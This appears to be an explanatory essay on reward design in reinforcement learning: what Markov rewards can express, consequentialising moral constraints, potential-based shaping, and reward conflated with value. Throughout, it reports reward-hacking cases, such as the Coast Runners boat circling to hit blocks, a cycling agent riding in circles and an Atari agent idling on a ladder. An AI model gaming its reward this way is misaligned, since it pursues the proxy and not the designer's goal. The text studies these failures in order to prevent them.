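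The designer can add a record of whether the robot has asked to the state, then use a transition reward that penalises only crossings without permission. This is better than giving the robot a reward of 2 for ringing the bell. That reward makes all three totals correct, but a robot that rings and takes the path anyway receives 12, so it will ring on every delivery.

### Moral theories as rankings of outcomes

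Philosophers have asked a similar question about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Douglas Portmore describes how philosophers take a theory that judges acts by something other than their outcomes and look for a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. This method, called consequentialising, works because philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include the act itself and everything else that would be true if someone performed it. A broken promise can then make an outcome worse even if nothing bad follows from it, just as a history reward can penalise a trespass that leaves no trace.

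In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown quotes the standard recipe from James Dreier's *Structures of normative theories* (1993), which is to build the features of an act that are relevant under a theory into the act's consequences. If the theory includes a side constraint against breaking promises, promise-breaking gets lexical priority, meaning that outcomes are ranked first by their broken promises and by anything else only to break ties. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder restates an absolute ban on lying as, roughly, an infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to her own lies.

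The words "her own" are essential. In Portmore's example, Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Ranking outcomes by overall goodness gives the wrong answer here, as it did for Anna. Consequentialisers therefore usually let the ranking vary from agent to agent, so that Abe ranks the outcome in which he breaks his promise below the one in which Bert and Carl break theirs.

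A reward function already has this feature because it applies to a particular agent. A penalty for the robot's own crossings gives the robot no reason to stop other robots from crossing. But the return adds up the robot's penalties over time, so the robot will cross once today to prevent three crossings of its own next week that would otherwise be unavoidable. Anna's constraint forbade that kind of trade, even in the bomb case.

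Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialised, even on a definition of consequentialism he designed to make this easy. He requires one ranking for everybody, which excludes Abe's. He also points to theories that allow moral dilemmas, such as one on which a person who has made two incompatible promises acts wrongly whatever she does. If she has finitely many options, any complete ranking puts at least one of them at the top, so that option is right under consequentialism. Reward functions have the same limit, because some policy in a finite problem always has the highest return. A designer can therefore penalise every option but cannot forbid them all.

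### A ranking that fits everything

If every moral theory could be restated as a ranking of outcomes, consequentialism would be empty. As Brown puts it, the claim that an act is right if and only if it maximises the good would then mean only that an act is right if and only if it is right. Restating a theory this way can also lose its explanation of why an act is wrong. Portmore's example is a theory on which lying is wrong because God forbids it. Its consequentialist counterpart also condemns lying, but only because outcomes in which the agent lies rank lower.

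Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about utility functions. Some people had argued that advanced AI systems will have coherent preferences, because others could exploit them otherwise, and will therefore pursue goals. Shah replied that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, whatever an agent does, its utility function could rate that exact history above every other.

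In an article for AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground, with a utility function that returns 1 if it does whatever it does. She also jokes that an airline might boast of having exploited its passengers. Someone who pays for a round trip may have cared about the holiday, but the trip was a waste if judged only by the final state, in which the passenger is back home with less money.

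If the objective can be any function of the history, the instruction to judge an agent only by its objective rules out no behaviour. The instruction has content only if someone restricts the objective, for example to final states or to a rule written down before the agent acts. A function fitted to an agent's past twitching doesn't predict how it will twitch next. But a designer who sets a penalty of 2 for trespass before training has committed herself to a standard that the robot may violate. The objection that the instruction is empty is therefore not a serious problem for her, because she wants to produce certain conduct and can explain elsewhere why it is right. The objection does undermine the inference that an agent must care only about results because its behaviour maximises some function.

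### What transition rewards cannot express

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. This is easy to satisfy when rewards can depend on the agent's whole history, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that it fails for some tasks when rewards can depend only on individual transitions.

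"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" distinguishes the task a designer has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it, and considers three ways of specifying the task. She can list the acceptable policies, rank policies from better to worse, or rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In a trajectory ranking, for example, she might prefer reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty. A reward function expresses the task if the returns from the starting state match the specification. For each type of specification, some combinations of task and environment have no reward function defined on individual transitions that expresses the task.

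Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot drives out to a customer and back, taking either the left or the right lane each way. Its owner wants to split the noise between the lanes, so the robot must use each lane once. Let x_L and x_R be the rewards for the left and right lanes on the way out, and y_L and y_R the rewards on the way back, with any discount already included.

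- Acceptable: left then right returns x_L + y_R, and right then left returns x_R + y_L.
- Unacceptable: left both ways returns x_L + y_L, and right both ways returns x_R + y_R.

The two acceptable returns add up to x_L + x_R + y_L + y_R, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the owner chooses. She objects to a combination of steps, but a transition reward can only score each step separately. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

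The owner could reward one acceptable round by giving 1 for going out on the left and 1 for coming back on the right. This round returns 2 and is the best policy. But its mirror image, which is just as acceptable, returns 0, less than the 1 returned for using the same lane both ways. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a transition reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But they note that training in a complex environment often fails to find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

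In the example of the neighbour's bell, three policies are acceptable and only crossing without asking is not. If the acceptable policies may have different returns, rewarding the agent for ringing the bell works, because all three then have higher returns than crossing without asking. If the acceptable policies must all share the highest return, no transition reward works. Abel and colleagues use the same pattern of three good policies and one bad one to distinguish these two standards.

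To see how common such failures are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, transition rewards could not express some of the sets, and they could express fewer of them when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so the experiment doesn't show how often they will run into the problem. A designer who knows the environment and can list the acceptable policies can check for it with the paper's efficient algorithm, which finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

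In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the theorem as saying that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. This is too strong, because if the agent has only one decision to make, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest can express any set of acceptable policies.

### The conditions for a reward to exist

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a transition reward can express. They start with preferences between prospects (probability distributions over histories) and state five conditions on these preferences.

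- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of them is preferred.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
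- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two prospects multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and they guarantee a utility function u over histories. The designer can then turn this utility into a reward for each step. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, the reward for t is u(h followed by t) − u(h). Such rewards can express many judgements of conduct, but calculating them may require the entire history. A preference can be expressed by a transition reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if it also meets the fifth condition.

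Sharing the lanes breaks the fifth condition, because coming back on the right is better after going out on the left but worse after going out on the right. The first step reverses the preference, which multiplying by a positive number or zero cannot do. The owner can fix this by enlarging the state, as with the neighbour's bell. If the robot's state at the customer's door includes the lane it came by, the owner can give a reward of 1 for returning by the other lane.

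Remembering past events adds few states when few facts matter, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number. If twenty neighbours might each have given permission, every position on the map has 2²⁰ versions, or more than a million. Reward machines, which keep track of the events that affect the reward, are one way to organise this memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies, much like the lane example, that reward machines can express but transition rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events in time, can also express it, but cannot express another ordering that transition rewards can.

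Enlarging the state does not help with judgements that break the other conditions. Someone who thinks that loyalty and fairness cannot be ranked against each other rejects completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals of this kind. An absolute ban on trespass breaks continuity. Delivering without trespass is better than staying at home, which is better than trespassing. But under the ban any chance of trespass is worse than staying at home, so no mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as staying at home. Engineers use limits on expected harm in constrained optimisation, and these can break both independence and continuity.

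### Conduct that never happened

Some judgements concern what an agent would or could do. Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts only one of them. Every reward function gives the two policies the same return. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, because the policies produce identical histories. This assumption is reasonable for an evaluator who cares only about what actually happens. But Aristotle required good acts to come from a settled character, and an owner who plans to move the robot to another town has practical reasons to care about what it would do there.

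Skalse and Abate study what they call modal tasks, such as always being *able* to return to the starting point. The agent must never enter a place from which it couldn't return, even if it never actually goes back. On a known map, the designer can find all such places and penalise entering them. But the resulting reward fits only that map, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a task in every environment. This is a serious limitation in practice, because designers often use reinforcement learning without a map.

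### An exchange rate against success

Skalse and Abate also consider a designer who has several reward functions, such as one for deliveries and one for staying off lawns, and a rule for ranking policies by how well they do on each. They prove that a single transition reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Lexical priority does not amount to a weighted sum except in degenerate cases, so a single reward function generally cannot reproduce Dreier's method for side constraints exactly.

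Suppose one trained robot delivers 99 per cent of its parcels but trespasses on one trip in a hundred, while another never trespasses but delivers only half. With a reward of 10 for each delivery and a penalty of c for each trespass, the robots average 9.9 − 0.01c and 5 per trip, so the second ranks higher only if c is above 490. Whatever penalty the designer chooses, the first robot would rank higher if it trespassed rarely enough. Under an absolute ban, the second robot is better however rarely the first trespasses.

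A defender of the ban can argue that it covers only crossings the robot chooses, so it doesn't forbid leaving the depot, even though any robot that leaves might skid onto a lawn. A transition reward can make the same distinction by penalising the action of turning onto the lawn instead of being on it. For a robot that follows the best policy, a large enough penalty then has the same effect as the ban. The penalty and the ban still differ for robots that have learned imperfectly and sometimes choose to cross.

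A designer can avoid setting an exchange rate by using several rewards without combining them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of transition rewards that characterises it. For the two lanes, one reward could count trips on the left and another trips on the right, and the agent would have to make at least one of each. This also removes the need for memory in the reward, but the agent no longer has a single number to maximise, so it needs a different training method.

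Even a reward function that ranks every policy correctly leaves out the reason for the ranking. Abel and Ho compare rewards to words and hold that a reward means a preference between policies. On this account, the courier company's penalty for muddy wheels means the same as a flower lover's penalty of the same size, as long as both rank the policies the same way.

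## When can intermediate rewards be added without changing the best behaviour?

A reward function can rank every policy correctly and still be nearly useless for training. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 10 at the customer's door and nothing anywhere else. A robot that starts by moving randomly may drive around a large town for days before it reaches the door, and until then it gets no reward to help it tell good turns from bad ones. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, such as a small bonus for every street closer to the customer, a practice called reward shaping. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, the idea goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple actions.

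The designer who adds such a bonus usually values the step, such as getting a parcel near the door, only as a means to the goal. But the agent maximises the sum of all its rewards, including the bonus, so the policy with the highest sum may no longer be the one the designer wanted.

### Three bonuses that went wrong

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

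Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem in a robot footballer. The designer wants goals but also rewards the robot for getting the ball, and the accumulated reward for touching it can exceed the reward for scoring. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is about an agent that steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it kept circling to hit the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

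Following Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what should be achieved, not how, would have prevented all three failures, but it would also have left the designers with the sparse reward they started with. Another remedy is to make the bonus small. The Brown slides mention carefully balancing the rewards as a possible fix for a cyclist that earns too much for staying upright, but describe this as tricky in practice. It would be better to know which bonuses are safe at any size.

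### Charging for retreat

Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a road with four places in a row and the goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the three forward steps before the last. Each of those steps now gives 2, while a backward step still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. The cyclist can repeat this loop any number of times and still collect the 100 afterwards, so it always gains by delaying the goal.

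If the designer also subtracts 3 for each backward step, going back gives a reward of −4 and the loop totals −2, the same as before the designer added any bonus. In effect, the designer has assigned the four places heights of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in height to the reward for each step. Any route that returns to its starting place has a total change in height of zero.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this bookkeeping into a theorem. Let a potential function Φ assign a number to every state, and add the following shaping reward to each move from s to s′:

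F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward. This holds for any Φ, however badly chosen.

The factor γ accounts for discounting. The agent receives γΦ(s′) when it arrives in s′, and the formula subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Discounted back to the time of arrival, that subtraction equals γΦ(s′), so it exactly cancels the amount the agent received.

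### The proof

The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the expectation is over the next state:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The two middle terms are the shaping reward F, so the equation becomes

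Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the shaped reward. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values of the shaped problem. These equal the original values minus Φ(s), which is the same for every action available in s, so the subtraction doesn't change which action has the largest value. If γ = 1, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state with no further rewards, and that the potential there be zero.

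The same subtraction works for any fixed policy π, so its value in the shaped problem is V^π(s) − Φ(s). From a given starting state, every policy loses the same amount, Φ(s), so shaping also preserves the order of bad policies and the gaps between their values. This answers Skalse and Abate's worry about the imperfect policies that training might produce. But if the original reward favours the wrong policy, the shaped reward will favour it too, so a designer can't use potential-based shaping to correct the mistake.

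*Reward Shaping* attributes a similar result to Porteus in 1975, more than two decades before Ng and colleagues. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse.

### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also call the potential-based form necessary, meaning that for any bonus F without this form, adding F makes a suboptimal policy optimal under some transition probabilities and some original reward. Potential-based bonuses are therefore the only additive ones that a designer who knows nothing about the environment can safely use. Other bonuses may still be harmless in particular environments.

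Suppose the bonus on Klassen's road is 1 instead of 3, with no charge for retreat. This bonus isn't potential-based, because riding back doesn't cancel the gain from riding forward. But each loop now has a total reward of −1, so the best policy is still to ride straight to the goal. If the penalty for each step fell to 0.25, a loop would be worth 0.5 and the cyclist would circle again. A designer therefore needs to know the step penalty to be sure that a bonus of 1 is safe.

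According to *Reward Shaping*, Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions about the transition dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. These can include more than potential-based bonuses, because they only have to work for that task.

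### The shaped reward as an advantage

The theorem allows any potential, but one choice is especially informative. If Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for taking a in s is

E[ R + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is the advantage of a over the best available action. In the parcel example, with delivery worth 10, a discount of 0.9 and no penalty for the flowers, the shaping works out as follows.

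| Step | Original reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to flower bed | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Flower bed to door | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Start to first stretch of path | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 | −1.71 |
| First to second stretch | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| Second to third stretch | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Third stretch to door | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

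The total is zero at every step except the one where the robot chooses the slower route. There it is −1.71, the loss that the shortcut would have avoided, so the robot no longer has to wait for the parcel to arrive to learn that it made a mistake. Delivery now earns nothing extra, because a robot next to the door was already certain to deliver.

This makes potential-based shaping a purely instrumental judgement of each step. The shaping reward depends only on how the agent's prospects change, so it cannot reward or penalise a step for its own sake. Suppose the owner tries to protect the flowers by giving the bed a potential of −2 and everything else zero. The robot loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on entering the bed. It gets 2 back on leaving, which is worth 1.8 when discounted to the time of entry, so the loss and gain cancel out.

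An owner who thinks the crossing is bad in itself has to put the penalty in the original reward. With a penalty of 2 on entry, the bed route returns 7 and the path 7.29. Shaping with the new V* then gives the robot −2 + 0.9 × 10 − 7.29 = −0.29 for entering the bed and zero for taking the path, but only because the original reward already penalises the crossing.

### Finding a potential

A designer who knew V* would have no need for training, so in practice Φ is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested how good it has to be in a grid world, a standard toy problem in which an agent moves between squares. The agent started in one corner, the goal was in the opposite corner, and every step cost 1. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so the experimenters estimated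 the value of a square as

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in squares) / 0.8

Away from the walls, this estimate nearly reproduces the advantage. An attempt to move towards the goal gains 0.8 squares on average, so it earns an average shaping reward of 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, which cancels the step's reward of −1. An attempt to move away earns −1 in shaping instead, for a total of −2. The experiments also tested ½Φ₀, a deliberately poor estimate of the value function. Agents learned faster with either potential than without shaping.

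In a second experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included a record of the flags collected. The experiment compared two potentials, one more finely tuned than the other. The simpler one was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is, on average, halfway to the next flag. With t fixed, each flag raises the potential by t/5. Shaping again sped up learning.

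Rewarding an agent for collecting flags resembles rewarding the boat for hitting green blocks, except that the agent can collect each flag only once and the potential accounts for the total flag reward. An agent that finishes receives 0.9t in shaping reward on any route, counting the final step. The hard part is choosing flags that lie on the way to the goal, which is the problem of designing subgoals.

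### The last step of an episode

The recovery of each advance depends on there being another step. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that ends after N steps. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

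The potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does. But the agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so the term with Φ(s_N) can change the best policy.

Grześ gives an example with two possible final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the state before them has a potential of zero, the agent receives 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. It therefore prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10. At γ = 0.9, it receives 900 for the first and 109 for the second.

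The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when a time limit cuts it off. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue. Grześ had earlier proposed making the shaping reward zero on the final transition, but that only moves the problem back one step, to the potentials of the states before the end.

With the correction, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) in every episode that starts in the same place. A cyclist that almost reaches the goal before time runs out therefore gets no more from shaping than one that never set off. This follows from treating progress purely as a means, since progress that doesn't lead to the goal has no instrumental value, though it seems harsh to anyone who thinks effort or progress deserves some credit.

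Adding the same number c to every reward does not change the best behaviour in a task that never ends, but it can change it in a task with episodes. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this bonus is equivalent to using the constant potential c/(γ − 1). The potential has to be zero at the end of an episode, so the constant bonus is no longer potential-based in a task with episodes. An agent that earns an extra 1 per step has a reason to delay finishing, and one that loses 1 per step has a reason to finish early, even in the wrong place.

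### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve Φ during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes how Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. The shaping reward becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where each state's potential is the value Φ gave it when the agent arrived there. The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is therefore the same one that was added when it entered, even if Φ has changed since, so the terms cancel as before.

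Potentials can also depend on actions, so they can encourage turning left at a particular spot as well as being near the door. But the optimal action values then shift by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses. Otherwise, the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one.

A method that Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2015 went wrong at this point. They wanted a program that could convert any advice from a person, given as a bonus for particular actions, into a potential. Their program learned Φ as a value function for the negative of the advice, so that γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) would come to equal the advice on average. They argued that if Φ started at zero, there was nothing to add back and the best policy would not change.

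Behboudian and colleagues showed that it isn't. The shaped values differ from the original ones by the current potential, Φ, which is no longer zero once it has been learned from the advice. The agent then receives the advice as a bonus, just as the cyclist received a bonus for riding towards the goal. The original tests missed the flaw because their advice was good. In one, the advice favoured moving right or down on a grid whose goal was at the bottom right.

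The 2020 paper derives a correction, but with this correction good advice no longer made learning faster. The paper then proposes a simpler method, which biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. The agent eventually learns from the original reward alone, so bad advice can delay it but cannot change which policy is best.

### Bonuses that depend on what the agent does

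All potential-based methods make the total shaping reward independent of the agent's choices. This condition is stricter than necessary to preserve the best policy. Suppose the parcel robot, with no penalty for the flowers, receives a bonus of 1 for choosing the path, and the bonus is never subtracted later. The path then returns 8.29, still less than the 9 for the bed, so the best policy hasn't changed. A bonus of 2 would change it, because without a bonus the path returns only 1.71 less than the bed.

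*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on this observation. The method starts from any bonus and uses the agent's running estimates of value to check each action. If an action is worse than the current policy's usual choice under the original reward, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, the method reduces the bonus until the action looks worse again. If an action is at least as good as the usual choice under the original reward, but the bonus would make it look worse, the method raises the bonus.

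This doesn't contradict the converse from 1999, which concerns a bonus fixed without knowledge of the task. The new method adjusts the bonus as the agent learns about the task, so its guarantee depends on the agent's estimates. The proof also assumes that training settles only on policies that no single change of action would, in a certain sense, improve.

Forbes and colleagues wanted to make exploration bonuses safe. These bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are very rare. But they can also distract the agent. Earlier researchers found that agents with such a bonus sought out risky situations in the game, and nicknamed this behaviour "dancing with skulls".

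Earlier methods for preserving the best policy did worse in this game than the plain exploration bonus. One of them subtracts the entire bonus on the last step of an episode. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction needed to cancel a bonus grows by a factor of 1/γ with every step. After 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, it is about 23,000 times the discounted bonus it cancels. Forbes and colleagues tried one run of each version, and the agent never scored a point. The fading method from 2020 did well at first, then lost ground as the bonus approached zero halfway through training.

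All three versions of the new method scored higher than these earlier ones, and the best also beat the plain exploration bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence from a single game, but the failure of the older methods shows that a method can satisfy the theorem and still make the agent worse at the task.

### What a limited learner reaches

The theorem is about which policies have the highest return, not which policy a learner will find in the time available. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that the potential affects Q-learning only as a change to the initial estimates would. Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just experienced towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Suppose one learner receives potential-based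 shaping rewards, while another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its initial estimates. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates throughout training.

The two learners also choose their actions with identical probabilities, provided the choice depends only on differences between estimates in the same state, as it does in most common methods. So in this setting, Φ is just an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually replaces. A good guess speeds up learning, but Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

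A perfect potential can fail too. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent V* as the potential on a 25 by 25 grid, so that every optimal action earned zero and every other action earned less. With all initial estimates at 0, the agent quickly found good routes but took much longer to become reliable. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, it failed to converge within 100,000 steps. When the estimates start at 1, every action at first earns less than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, often several times. When they start at −1, a mediocre action that earns −0.05 gets a higher estimate than the untried actions, so the agent repeats it.

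They suggest shifting the potential by a constant to match the initial estimates and the ordinary reward per step. In one version of their grid world, only agents with the right shift found the best policy in the time allowed. In another, where each step gave a reward of -1, the right shift gave large rewards for ending an episode anywhere. Some runs got stuck returning to the place where a time limit had once ended an episode.

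Discounting can also reverse the signal a designer intended. If γ = 0.99 and a step raises the potential from 50 to 50.5, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005, so the agent receives a small penalty for making progress. The states that follow make up for this in the long run, but early in training the agent has only the penalty to learn from.

Robotics engineers sometimes give up strict invariance to keep training stable. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run, with shaping for an upright body, a suitable height and symmetrical legs. They found that discounting the potential made training unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), although the task itself had a discount of 0.99. Compared with the correct formula, this adds a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′), or 1 per cent of the potential,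 at every step, which slightly rewards the robot for being upright for its own sake.

Learning was only marginally faster with the potential-based rewards than with ordinary bonuses for the same features. Their main benefit was that they were much easier to tune, because Jeon and colleagues could change their size without spoiling the result. Potential-based rewards mostly cancel out, so their size matters much less than the size of an ordinary bonus, which competes with the task.

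The gap between the best policy and the learned one can matter for behaviour as well as speed. In the earlier example, the owner penalises entry to the flower bed by 2, which makes the path better by 7.29 to 7. To speed up training, she adds a potential of −5 for each unit of straight-line distance from the door. The start is two units from the door, the flower bed is one, and the three stretches of path are three, two and one. Entering the bed now earns −2 + 0.9 × (−5) + 10 = 3.5 immediately, while starting along the path earns 0.9 × (−15) + 10 = −3.5. Over the whole trip, the path is still better by 0.29, as the theorem guarantees.

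But a Q-learner that starts with all its estimates at zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate will try the bed, receive a positive reward, and never go back to the path. Without the shaping, the penalty of 2 would have led the same learner to settle on the path. Random exploration would eventually correct the error, but the robot would have to travel the path at least four times before its estimate for that route overtook the one for the bed. If the owner stops training before then, her robot will drive through the flowers, even though the best policy under its reward is to go round them.

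## What happens when a means is rewarded as if it were the goal?

Shaping with V* rewards the agent for changes in value, which cancel out when it returns to an earlier state. If the agent is instead rewarded for being in states where V* is high, it can collect that reward on every visit, as the cyclist and the boat did with their bonuses. Marklund and colleagues study how much of V* a reward can contain before the agent stops pursuing the goal, and show that in some environments a very small amount is enough to make it stop.

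### A three-state example

They say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if it has the form

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the true reward and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The proxy may also differ from this mixture by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Neither affects which policy is best, because the task never ends and Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step, without discounting. In this setting, V* measures how far the rewards from a state onward will exceed the long-run average in total.

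The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. In the first two states, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving from the intermediate state always leads to the goal, and from the goal the agent always returns to the common state.

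Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and sets the proxy reward for the intermediate state to 1, leaving the other two rewards unchanged. The full cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to go to the intermediate state and stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step. Any proxy reward for the intermediate state above about 0.2, or 1 per cent of the reward for the goal, has this effect.

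The table shows what happens when the proxy is a mixture of r and V*. Only differences in V* matter, so the table sets V* to zero in the common state.

| | True reward | V* | Proxy, β = 0.05 | Proxy, β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 18.63 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.99 | 19.98 |
| Average for the full cycle | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
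| Average for staying in the intermediate state | −1 | 18.63 | −0.02 | 0.96 |

The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal, because the goal is one certain step away. A small share of V* is therefore enough to turn the state's reward from negative to positive. The best policy changes when β reaches about 0.061, so a proxy that is 93 per cent true reward produces the worst possible behaviour.

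Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under the proxy has an average true reward of −1. The environment here is chosen after the degree of conflation is fixed, but in a given environment, a sufficiently small β does no harm, as the column for 0.05 shows. The threshold in this example is roughly ε + 1/M, which is 0.06 for the numbers above and 0.002 if the goal is worth 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000. Making the goal more valuable doesn't protect the designer, because the value of the intermediate state rises with it.

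### When conflation does harm

The example is so sensitive because the agent cannot visit the high-reward state often, and it can easily keep visiting a state that has a high value but a reward well below average.

If either property is missing, the same mistake can be harmless. Suppose an attempt to leave the common state succeeds half the time. A cycle then takes four steps on average, and with a proxy reward of 1 for the intermediate state, it earns 21/4 = 5.25 per step, compared with 1 per step for staying in the intermediate state. Or suppose the agent has to leave the intermediate state after one step. It then has to pass through the goal before it can collect the proxy reward again.

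The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also expect that rewards learned in practice will rarely be an exact mixture of r and V*. For larger environments they rely on examples, including a real one from Borja Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which agents played video games for rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

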